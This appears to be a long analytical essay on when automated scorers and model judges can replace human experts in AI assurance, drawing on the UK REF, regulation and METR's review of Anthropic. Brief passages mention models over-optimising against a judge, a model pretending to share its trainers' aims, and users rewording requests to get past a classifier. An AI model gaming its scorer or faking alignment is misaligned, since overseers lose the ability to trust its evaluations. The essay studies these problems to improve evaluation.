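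Retraining the scorer works better than shuffling its criteria, but it needs new judgements each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly collected preferences on the latest model's answers and retrained the scorer on all preferences gathered so far. Over-optimisation decreased with each round. Most of the benefit came by the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment used small models, and the preferences came from another model instead of human judges.

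Keeping a benchmark's tests secret helps only if the solutions are secret too. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests were hidden but the solutions were public. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, and cites its GDPval benchmark, in which trained reviewers also grade the answers. OpenAI's remedy for an automated score that is no longer useful therefore involves paying experts to assess the work again.

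### How often to check a scorer

Netflix has published an unusually detailed routine for checking a scorer in use. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe model judges that check short explanations of why a viewer might like a programme. Each week, at least three people rated about 300 explanations, including some that the judges had rejected. Kong and colleagues treated the majority verdict as correct and set this minimum for a judge's score:

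minimum = raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 against the majority, the judge needs at least 0.88 to pass. If they score 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, the judge needs only about 0.72. The rule allows for hard material, but it also lets a much weaker judge pass whenever the raters disagree, so it would be a poor choice for a safety decision.

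The judges stayed above the minimum throughout a five-week trial. The test was fairly gentle because the system could revise a rejected explanation only three times and Netflix did not train its explanation writer on the judges' verdicts. The weekly reading still uncovered confusing explanations that met every criterion, which the agreement figures would not have revealed. It also required at least 900 human ratings a week, although the judges were handling hundreds of thousands of explanations.

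An automated judge can also change without anyone noticing, for example when its supplier updates the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises evaluators to revalidate a judge after every such update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and having the current judge rescore them regularly. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a real model update in all 60 trials. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive, raised false alarms in 75% of trials where nothing had changed, because every repeat is another chance of a false alarm.

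However, testing the judge on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal over-optimisation. The judge may grade those answers exactly as before while the model learns to produce new ones that the judge overrates. Detecting this requires people to grade the model's current answers, including the highest-scoring ones.

How often a score should be checked depends on how strongly people or training programs are pushing it up. The Italian figures shifted over several years, while Yang and colleagues' medical model peaked and then declined within a single training run. A developer who trains on a score should therefore check it during every run and again before release. For a judge that only monitors a product, a regular sample like Netflix's may be enough, with an extra check whenever the judge changes or its scores begin to affect pay or release decisions.

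## How does AI assurance differ from research assessment?

Universities submit finished work to the REF for grading. AI developers test systems that they keep changing, that people use constantly, and that can do serious damage with a single answer. Some of these differences make it easier to justify replacing experts with a score, and some make it harder.

### One bad answer in a thousand

REF money is spread over many outputs, so a wrong grade for one article costs a department little, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. In contrast, one failure of an AI system can cause harm that its many good answers do not repair. An error rate that is tolerable in research assessment can therefore be alarming in AI assurance.

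Suppose a program grades 1,000 papers, 50 from each of 20 departments, and gets 5% of them wrong. All 50 mistakes confuse three stars with four, and half of them are too generous. An average department has two or three wrong grades. Using Traag and Waltman's figures for 2017–18, each mistake changes a department's funding by about £8,000 a year. Some of the mistakes cancel out, so a department would on average receive about £10,000 a year too much or too little. That is unfair, but the department would survive it, and the next assessment round may correct it.

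Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 20 contain dangerous instructions. A 5% error rate again means 50 mistakes, but very different classifiers can have that rate.

| Classifier | Dangerous responses missed (of 20) | Harmless responses blocked (of 980) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| B | 1 | 49 | 5% |
| C | 20 | 30 | 5% |
| Blocks nothing | 20 | 0 | 2% |

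The classifier that blocks nothing has the lowest error rate but is useless. Classifier B is wrong equally often about harmless and dangerous responses, so it needlessly annoys 49 people and still lets one dangerous response through.

A user can also try again. If B has a 5% chance of missing each dangerous response, and the attempts are independent, someone who rewords a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous response past it. After 60 attempts the chance is 95%, and a user who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

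High stakes make it harder to rely on a score alone, but an expert panel cannot review each chatbot reply in the second before it is sent. In practice, developers add more safeguards, such as a second filter that fails on different cases. People then choose how strict the filters should be and read samples of what got through.

Many decisions about AI carry no such risk. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots explains tax forms better has a problem much like the REF's, with small harms spread over many cases. Replacing human reviewers with an automated score requires much weaker evidence in such cases.

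### Few experts and no settled method

REF panels draw on disciplines that have trained specialists for generations. Two chemists may disagree about an article, but there are thousands of chemists, and they learned their standards from many of the same examples. If a panel member has to withdraw because an article comes from their own university, another can take over.

The science of whether people could lose control of an AI system is much younger than research assessment. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra also considers most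 companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Outside investigators should therefore work less like auditors with a checklist and more like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for ways to test them.

This makes replacement harder to justify. Testing an automated scorer against human reviewers is only informative if the reviewers know what to look for. If they are still working that out, their agreement or disagreement with the scorer is weak evidence of its accuracy.

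But immature expertise also means there is less reliable human judgement to lose. On most safety proposals, the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, so replacing one of them with a program on those proposals would have lost little reliable judgement, though it would not have added any.

A shortage of qualified evaluators adds to the pressure to automate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. Expertise includes knowing how tests can go wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Independence rules out holding shares in the company. Few people have both, since many of those who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that build them.

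AI evaluators can sometimes rely on an established community of experts in another field. A hospital that wants to check a chatbot's advice on blood pressure can ask doctors, and a software project can ask its maintainers. In such cases, the British method of comparing scores with expert grades works about as well as it did in research assessment. Such communities are scarcest for questions about the most capable systems.

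### An object that changes

An evaluator can run an AI system thousands of times under different conditions to see what changes. A research assessment panel cannot test an article this way, because the text is fixed at publication and the panel cannot ask the authors to write it again.

If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 runs of the same request, an expert who reads a single transcript will almost certainly miss the fault. A program that makes 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of detecting it at least once, provided that the scorer recognises it. Evaluators can also change one word of a request at a time, or plant a fault and check whether the test detects it. Human reviewers could not do this repetitive work by hand, so the case for automation is stronger in AI assurance than it was in the REF.

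Test results for an AI system apply only to the version tested. A developer may retrain the model, give it new tools or rewrite its instructions, and any of these can change how it behaves and which mistakes the scorer makes. Evaluation methods can also become unreliable. By February, METR (2026) considered its trial method for measuring how AI affects programmers' productivity unreliable. *The Metric Tide*'s comparison with the panels' grades from 2014 is still informative about citations, whereas an equally old comparison between a model judge and its human labellers would be only of historical interest.

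Assessors may not even know which system they should test. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model may already be doing research inside a company while the public knows only its predecessor. Someone who tests released products can therefore carefully assess a system that its developer no longer relies on.

### Verdicts that arrive too late

The REF can take years because most of the research it grades will still matter when the results come out. In AI, a sound assessment may come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but it was published on 5 November, 113 days later.

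Speed is a real argument for replacing human review with automated scoring. If a decision is due within days, a mediocre score now may be more useful than an excellent expert opinion in four months. Continuous use of an AI system also produces evidence that the REF never gets, such as complaints, incidents and corrections. If a coding assistant passes an automated check but programmers keep undoing its changes, the developer will find out within weeks and can withdraw it.

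That second argument does not hold where the first failure would already do serious harm. A developer cannot learn by trial and error whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. It has to judge that risk before release, when it has the least evidence from real use.

### When a failure is a fact

Four stars mean "world-leading", and an article is world-leading partly because the world's researchers think it is. Its significance depends on whether others take up its ideas. If a program gave four stars to an article that every physicist thought trivial, the program might turn out to be right in thirty years, but nobody could show now that it was right. *The Metric Tide* therefore has a good reason to make agreement with the panels a necessary condition.

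AI failures are often facts that do not depend on expert opinion, such as a program crashing, a wrong payroll total, or an agent deleting a customer's files. In those cases, evaluators can test a scorer against the facts, so the scorer does not have to agree with experts. This difference from research assessment does more than any other to make human review easier to replace.

AI assurance differs from research assessment in fewer cases than it may seem to. Understanding AI, a newsletter, observes that people may disagree about whether a complex workplace task has been done well, even after it is finished. They struggle to judge human workers on such tasks too. The problem will grow as AI takes on jobs that last weeks. Whether a chatbot answered a distressed teenager well is partly a question of values, and equally trained people may disagree about it.

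Some facts also can't be known before an AI system is released. Whether the system will ever act against its operators is a matter of fact, but nobody can check it in advance. People can only argue from test results to a prediction, and someone has to read and assess that argument, much as they would a research article.

### What European law asks of people

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and policing. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment (Article 43), which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Developers may do this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, but an independent body must do it for some biometric systems and for many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity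 and keeps the declaration for ten years.

Article 14 concerns human oversight while the system is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand and override its output, and to stop the system. They should also know about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

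Neither article requires a person to grade the outputs in a test. A developer could have a model grade them all and still comply, as long as the evidence was sound and somebody took responsibility for it.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU had adopted the duty to assess before the methods for doing so were fully written down, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators wanted the necessary technical standards and support in place before the duties applied.

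General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, come under separate rules. Their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign agree that the models posing the greatest risks will be evaluated by independent outsiders as well as by the developer. The code makes exceptions for a model that resembles one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception seems to have been written in the expectation that qualified evaluators would be scarce.

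### American deadlines and British tests

In the United States, the main official guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. NIST, the government's standards agency, released a draft of it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for public comment in January 2026. The draft describes automated benchmarks as useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". *The Metric Tide* takes a similar view of citations, but NIST recommends benchmarks most to organisations that lack experts, which are also the least able to notice when a score is wrong.

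In July, an international network of government AI institutes set similar limits on its guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance leaves out how to interpret results, how to test AI agents, and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Those parts of an evaluation need the most judgement, so the official advice is most complete for the parts that can be mostly automated.

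Outside auditors are about to become more common. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, and in December they agreed dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
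| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and as Stan notes, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts immediately will have little to audit against.

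Britain relies on government testers. A Foreign Office minister said in a written answer of 3 December that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Developers can refuse testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. For private auditors, the government published a roadmap in 2025 that listed shortages of skills and of access to companies' information among the obstacles, and proposed a voluntary code of ethics as a first step towards building a profession.

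This still leaves many uses for automated evidence. A score is enough by itself when someone can check it against a known answer and a mistake is easy to reverse, as with nightly tests of a new version of a translation tool. An automated check is also enough for a formal proof once people have vetted the statement being proved. Systems that block replies as they appear have to rely on automated scores because people can't review each reply in time.

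A person should sign off on an AI system when a single failure could do severe harm and the evidence consists of tests from which somebody must predict what the system will do. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable, because measurement cannot settle that question. Sign-off helps only if the person signing has examined the argument for release and some of the raw evidence. A manager who approves a release after checking only that the tests passed takes the blame for any accident without having done anything to prevent it.

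### What METR added to a number

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrates what outside experts can contribute. METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models than before. This matters because AI now helps to build its own successors, and faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training metrics, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

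A simple calculation from Anthropic's index combining many benchmarks showed that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. After eleven weeks, most of the METR team reached a similar estimate, concluding that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast.

The estimate is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Brinsa notes that the interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

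METR also looked for the cause of the speed-up, which benchmark scores don't show. It ruled out faster growth in computing power. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had removed the day or two of programming that each used to take. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain.

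In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This was some of the most striking evidence, but METR gave it little weight, treating it as very loose evidence about a different question. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for a training run, and all ten may fail. A program that averaged every available figure would have included this one unless someone had programmed it to leave it out.

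The experts were just as useful when they assessed an argument. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, so a fixed check would have passed it. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

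METR (2026) was harsher in an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. The argument also did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. A good panel member makes this sort of criticism of an article, and it would have been just as valid if every number in the report had been correct.

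METR depended on evidence from the organisation it was assessing, as a REF panel does when it reads an environment statement. It worked from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe.

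Readers can check the calculation from benchmarks, but not most of the evidence that persuaded the experts. They have to rely on METR's word for that evidence, which METR itself thought was not ideal. The REF does not publish the grades of individual articles, but most of the articles are public, so any physicist who doubts a department's result can read its work.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. If so, publishing them might increase the risk METR was studying, so the reason is not merely commercial. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart. Anthropic also limited the review midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

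Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued two months earlier that the arrangement could not work because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. Details that emerged later support parts of this argument. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

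METR still published unwelcome findings, including the doubt about the threshold. It seems to have been independent enough to disagree in public, though not to obtain or publish whatever it wanted. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives the best reason for wanting more independence. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies will find it harder to choose evaluators who go easy on them.

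Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. The company refused on 4 December. In a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

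If Anthropic agrees, a handful of MPs will be able to see whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Few of them are likely to have the training to judge that evidence, and scientists with the training would still have to rely on METR.

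## Can the five principles be turned into conditions for AI assessment?

The five principles of *The Metric Tide* describe good practice but do not specify what would count as failing. A developer could endorse all five and still not know whether a model judge may approve its next chatbot. Making such a decision requires turning each principle into a condition with a test.

No published work appears to have done this for AI evaluation, so the conditions below are an original construction.

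### The nearest attempts

Several people have applied responsible metrics to AI that scores research, which is a different problem from scoring AI. In 2022 Thelwall and colleagues assessed their own grading program against *The Metric Tide* and the Leiden Manifesto. They thought it did well on robustness, because they had chosen its inputs carefully, and on diversity, because people would still assess books and performances. Transparency was harder to achieve, because universities would probably never learn which articles the program had graded.

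Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, applied the ten Leiden principles to language models and found all of them still relevant. Thelwall added two more principles, that evaluators should weigh a method's costs against its benefits and comply with copyright law.

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) comes closer to judging what AI produces. It concerns research software, some of which people now write with AI, and adopts the idea from DORA and the Leiden Manifesto that people should be able to verify the measures applied to them. It advises reviewers of code written with AI's help to consider what the tests were meant to check and where the code came from, rather than relying only on passed tests and the number of changes.

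AI researchers have given similar advice. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommended using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) looks for precedents in the testing of bridges, medicines and food.

### Does humility rule out replacement?

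The principle of humility, that numbers should support expert assessment and not supplant it, has to come first. Read strictly, it means no score may decide a case by itself. On that reading, it cannot help anyone work out when replacement is acceptable, because it never allows replacement.

This strict reading avoids arguments about error margins and prevents an organisation from turning a supplementary score into a replacement through a series of small savings. It also keeps experts in practice. Gadd and Parsons warn that people can lose expertise when they move from analysis to oversight, so by the 2030s or 2040s too few people may be able to check an AI system's assessments of research.

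But the strict reading would also forbid practices that few people object to. Mathematicians let software decide whether millions of lines of formal proof are valid, and chatbot operators let classifiers block replies that no person could read in time. It would forbid triage too, for every case that no expert opens. Organisations would probably ignore such a rule, or obey it by having someone approve scores without reading anything.

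The principle can also be read as saying that experts keep the decision unless whoever wants to replace them proves that, for that particular decision, the score meets standards fixed beforehand. Thelwall and colleagues took roughly this view in 2022. They accepted that letting a program grade articles alone would break the Leiden rule about supporting experts, but thought this reasonable if the error was "known, measurable and (in general) accepted by those evaluated". This reading also fits *The Metric Tide*'s expectation that better and more trusted indicators could one day reduce peer review.

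Its weakness is that the organisation hoping to save money usually collects the evidence. If a developer tries ten bad scorers, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer should therefore have to disclose every scorer it tried and test the chosen one on new cases.

Acceptance is also a weaker safeguard in AI than in research, because universities have a reason to object to a scorer that makes mistakes about their articles, while a developer would accept one that was too lenient with its chatbot. The people whose acceptance matters most are those the mistakes would harm, usually the users.

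Under either reading, experts decide when there is no evidence about the score, but evidence can change this arrangement only under the burden-of-proof reading. The remaining conditions set out what that evidence should include.

### Robustness

*The Metric Tide* defined robustness as using the best possible data, but a poor indicator can meet that standard. Citation counts from a flawless database would still miss most of what REF panels value. A testable condition for AI assessment would require a scorer's errors, on new cases of the kind it will decide, to stay within limits that people set before seeing the results. The evidence would be a table of errors at the level at which decisions are made, and the share of cases the scorer could not grade.

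Many AI benchmarks would not meet that standard. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that only 16% of the studies reviewed used statistical methods to compare models.

The cases should be new because a model may remember old ones. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Among papers whose results were already public, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 that it claimed to recognise, compared with an expected five.

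The limits must also cover more than correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges mark Brazilian students' practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, even though every judge's correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adjusting the scores against a small sample of human-marked essays removed most of this error. At the worst-affected pass mark, it cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%.

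A scorer can meet this condition only if somebody knows the right answers, or at least if experts agree on them, and for the most serious AI risks neither may be true. A good scorer would then fail along with the bad ones, because nobody could tell them apart.

### Transparency

The transparency condition is that an outsider can rerun the scorer on the same cases and get the same results within a stated margin, and that developers can check the verdicts on their own systems. According to Thelwall, evaluators using a language model would have to publish the prompts, the model's exact name and version, any special settings, and the random seed, a number that makes the model's random choices repeatable.

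Model judges that run on a supplier's computers often fail this condition. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) records that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered fixed, dated versions of its models but Anthropic and Google did not, so those two companies' models could change without the evaluator knowing. Suppliers also withdraw models. One of Sunkavalli's judges marked the Portuguese essays but became unavailable before it could mark a second set in English.

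Guo measured how much a new model version can change verdicts on papers. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share that Claude rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released seven months apart. On 60 submissions, the share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version twice changed at most five verdicts in a sample of 24 papers, so chance cannot explain the drop. Telling both versions of Claude that the conference accepts about 30% of papers still left a gap of 79 points in the 24-paper sample.

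A pass mark set for the older version of Claude would have been useless for the newer one, even though the newer one may well have been the better reader. The newer version's reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version, and another model found that the papers' text supported a similar share of each version's listed weaknesses (83% and 87%).

Evaluators can avoid unannounced changes to the judge model by using an open one and keeping a copy. But the developer under assessment can then download the same model and practise against it without limit. Developers have a strong incentive to do this. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

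Test questions raise the same conflict. Developers cannot fully verify a result without seeing the tests, but they can train on any tests they have seen. An evaluator with 1,000 secret tests could publish a random 200 after each round and replace them. Developers could then check the scoring on a fair sample while most of the tests stayed secret. But if each new test took an expert 40 hours, as FrontierCode's tasks did, the replacements would take 8,000 hours per round.

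An independent body could instead hold the tests and investigate complaints. This would cost less, but developers would have to trust that body, much as universities trust the REF with its unpublished grades.

### Diversity

A scorer that works well on average may work badly for some languages, subjects or people. The condition is therefore that it stays within its error limits for each important group the decision affects. People should keep making the decisions for any group where the scorer exceeds those limits.

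In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the marking instructions had little effect on the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but a larger effect in English (0.56). The essays and marking schemes also differed between the two languages, so language may not be the cause. Still, an evaluator who had checked only the Portuguese results would have been too confident about the English ones.

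Reliability also varies by subject. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that a new version of the model Mistral-Small gave 93% of machine-learning proposals the same score, although it could still distinguish between cases in code review. In an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Thelwall reported that ChatGPT rated post-humanism highly but not articles in *The Lancet*, and would write detailed evaluations of papers that did not exist. ChatGPT also gives higher average scores to some countries than to others, and Thelwall, in a later review, considers it unclear whether this reflects bias or a real difference in quality.

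There is less evidence about culture, apart from the replacement test in which three model judges failed among Latinx annotators. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) recommends that benchmark designers consider different cultural contexts, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarking contributes to cultural imperialism in AI. If the judge and all the human labellers share one culture's standards, breaking down the results will not reveal the problem, so the evaluator needs labels from people in each cultural group.

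*The Metric Tide* also recommended a range of indicators, but Guo's results suggest that several AI judges often will not correct one another's mistakes. Four leading models from three companies reviewed 12 papers that had won awards at major conferences, and all four put the same six on the reject side. If each model had rejected award-winning papers at the same rate but independently of the others, all four would have rejected only about two of the 12. The two OpenAI models rejected nearly everything, so most of the evidence comes from the overlap between Gemini and Claude. Award committees can be wrong too, but evaluators should not count four similar verdicts as four independent opinions.

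Testing every group can become impractical. Ten languages and ten subjects make 100 combinations, and 100 labelled cases for each would require 10,000 expert judgements. If the test wrongly fails a good scorer 5% of the time, a scorer that is good enough in all 100 combinations would still fail in about five. Evaluators therefore have to choose beforehand which groups to test, based on where mistakes are likely or would do most harm, and should not let the scorer decide alone for groups they have not tested.

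### Reflexivity

The reflexivity condition should require a scorer to stay within its limits on material that people or models produced after they had a reason to raise the score. The evidence must include fresh expert judgements of current outputs, especially those with the highest scores.

Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI governance has worsened Goodhart's problem by relying so heavily on measurement. Thelwall expects a version of this problem in research, where authors might ask a language model to rewrite an article for a higher score and produce something like a press release. But Thelwall doubts this would always work, because models differ and journal reviewers may reject exaggerated claims.

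The main objection is the cost of checking the scorer. When there is strong pressure to raise scores, checking might require so many fresh expert judgements that replacing the experts saves nothing. An organisation should therefore subtract the cost of the checks from its estimated savings before it replaces anyone. If it cannot afford the checks, it should reduce the pressure by no longer training models or paying people on the basis of the score.

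### What the principles leave out

Curry and colleagues had already recommended redefining responsible metrics in 2022. For AI assessment, at least four things are missing from the original list.

One condition should be that a scorer does at least nearly as well as a qualified person on the same cases, with the acceptable shortfall fixed beforehand. Guo compared rankings by Claude Opus 5.5 with the average rating of two human reviewers on 99 papers and found a correlation of 0.44. A third human reviewer reached only 0.23 on the same papers, and without that baseline 0.44 would look weak. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.42, so the difference could be due to chance.

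The principles also omit the consequences of each kind of error. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) includes proportionality among its six principles, meaning that riskier and more capable models need deeper evaluation. Under Thelwall's cost–benefit principle, full expert review may be irresponsible for a minor decision. Applying that principle can also correct hopes of large savings, since by Thelwall's figures expert review made up only about 5% of the cost of REF 2021. Anyone proposing to replace experts should have to state the consequences of a missed fault and of a false alarm, and who would bear them.

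The assessor's independence matters more in AI assessment than in the REF, because AI developers often test their own products, whereas universities do not run the panels that grade them. Abdu and Jacobs point out that AI companies also play a leading part in designing and marketing AI evaluations. The condition should be that nobody who gains from a pass has sole control over the choice of scorer, tests or pass mark. Hiring an outside auditor only partly meets this condition if the developer selects and pays the auditor.

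Finally, the conditions must include a rule for withdrawing permission. Zhang and Yang offer a practical basis for one. Before a new version of a judge scores anything important, it scores a fixed set of cases, which takes about 200 model calls. The evaluator then acts on what has changed.

| What the new version does | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Gives nearly everything the same score | Stop using it |
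| Puts the cases in a different order | Score all the cases again with the new version |
| Scores higher or lower but keeps the order | Adjust the scale |

Zhang and Yang set the rule's exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule correctly diagnosed two later pairs of models. Smaller checks may also be enough to detect a change. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays would have been enough to detect four of the five version changes, though the smallest change needed about 100.

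Permission should cover the prompt as well as the model, since changing the prompt can also change the scores. Li simulated such a change by telling the same judge to be stricter and to choose the lower of two scores whenever it was unsure.

A company can withdraw an automated scorer only if somebody can take over its work. If the company dismisses its reviewers when the scorer passes, and discovers a year later that the scorer has become unreliable, it may have to keep using the scorer anyway. The cost of replacing human review therefore includes keeping a few experts in regular practice.

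### Ranking drafts of a model

Suppose a laboratory has 20 drafts of a model and wants to continue training the best four. A wrong choice wastes some computing power, but the laboratory can save the other drafts and return to them. The laboratory needs the judge to rank the drafts roughly correctly, even if some scores are wrong.

The evidence is most favourable for this kind of use. Claude Opus 4.6's and Opus 5.5's rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, even though the shares of papers they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. A judge may therefore rank drafts fairly well even if it is poor at determining whether a draft is good enough.

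The laboratory should still score every draft with the same version of the judge. When Zhang and Yang updated a Qwen judge, 37% of the proposals in its top 30% changed, although they classed the update as mainly a shift in the scale. If the judge changed after the tenth draft, the laboratory could choose a draft because the judge had changed, not because the model was better. The laboratory should also use a judge from another company, and never the one whose scores it uses to train the model.

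With these precautions, the score can replace people in the early rounds. The conditions on transparency and independence can be loose, because the laboratory's mistakes mostly harm the laboratory itself. In the last round, the remaining drafts may be too similar for the judge to separate reliably, so the laboratory should use the score only for triage. People can then compare the three or four finalists, which also gives the laboratory a regular check on the judge.

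### Filtering routine outputs

Now suppose an online shop's chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day, of which 500 contain a wrong price or a wrong refund rule. A filter stops 450 of these, along with 1,990 correct replies (2% of all correct replies). Staff deal with each stopped reply at a cost of £1. The table shows the total daily cost if each wrong reply that reaches a customer costs the shop £2 or £20.

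| Cost of each wrong reply | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | £1,000 | £2,540 |
| £20 | £10,000 | £3,440 |

The filter has the same error rates in both rows, but it wastes money in one and saves a lot in the other. It is worth using if a wrong reply costs more than about £5.40, which the shop could not have worked out from an agreement rate alone.

If the filter passes the other conditions, it can replace people for the 97,560 replies it lets through each day and serve as triage for the 2,440 it stops. The shop would need separate results for each language it serves and a new check whenever the judge or its instructions change.

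Staff would learn more about the filter by planting 300 replies with known errors and counting how many it stops than by reading a random sample of passed replies. The planted replies would measure its catch rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Only about one in 2,000 passed replies is wrong, so a random sample of 300 would have an 86% chance of containing no errors. Staff should also read customers' complaints, which may reveal errors that nobody thought to plant.

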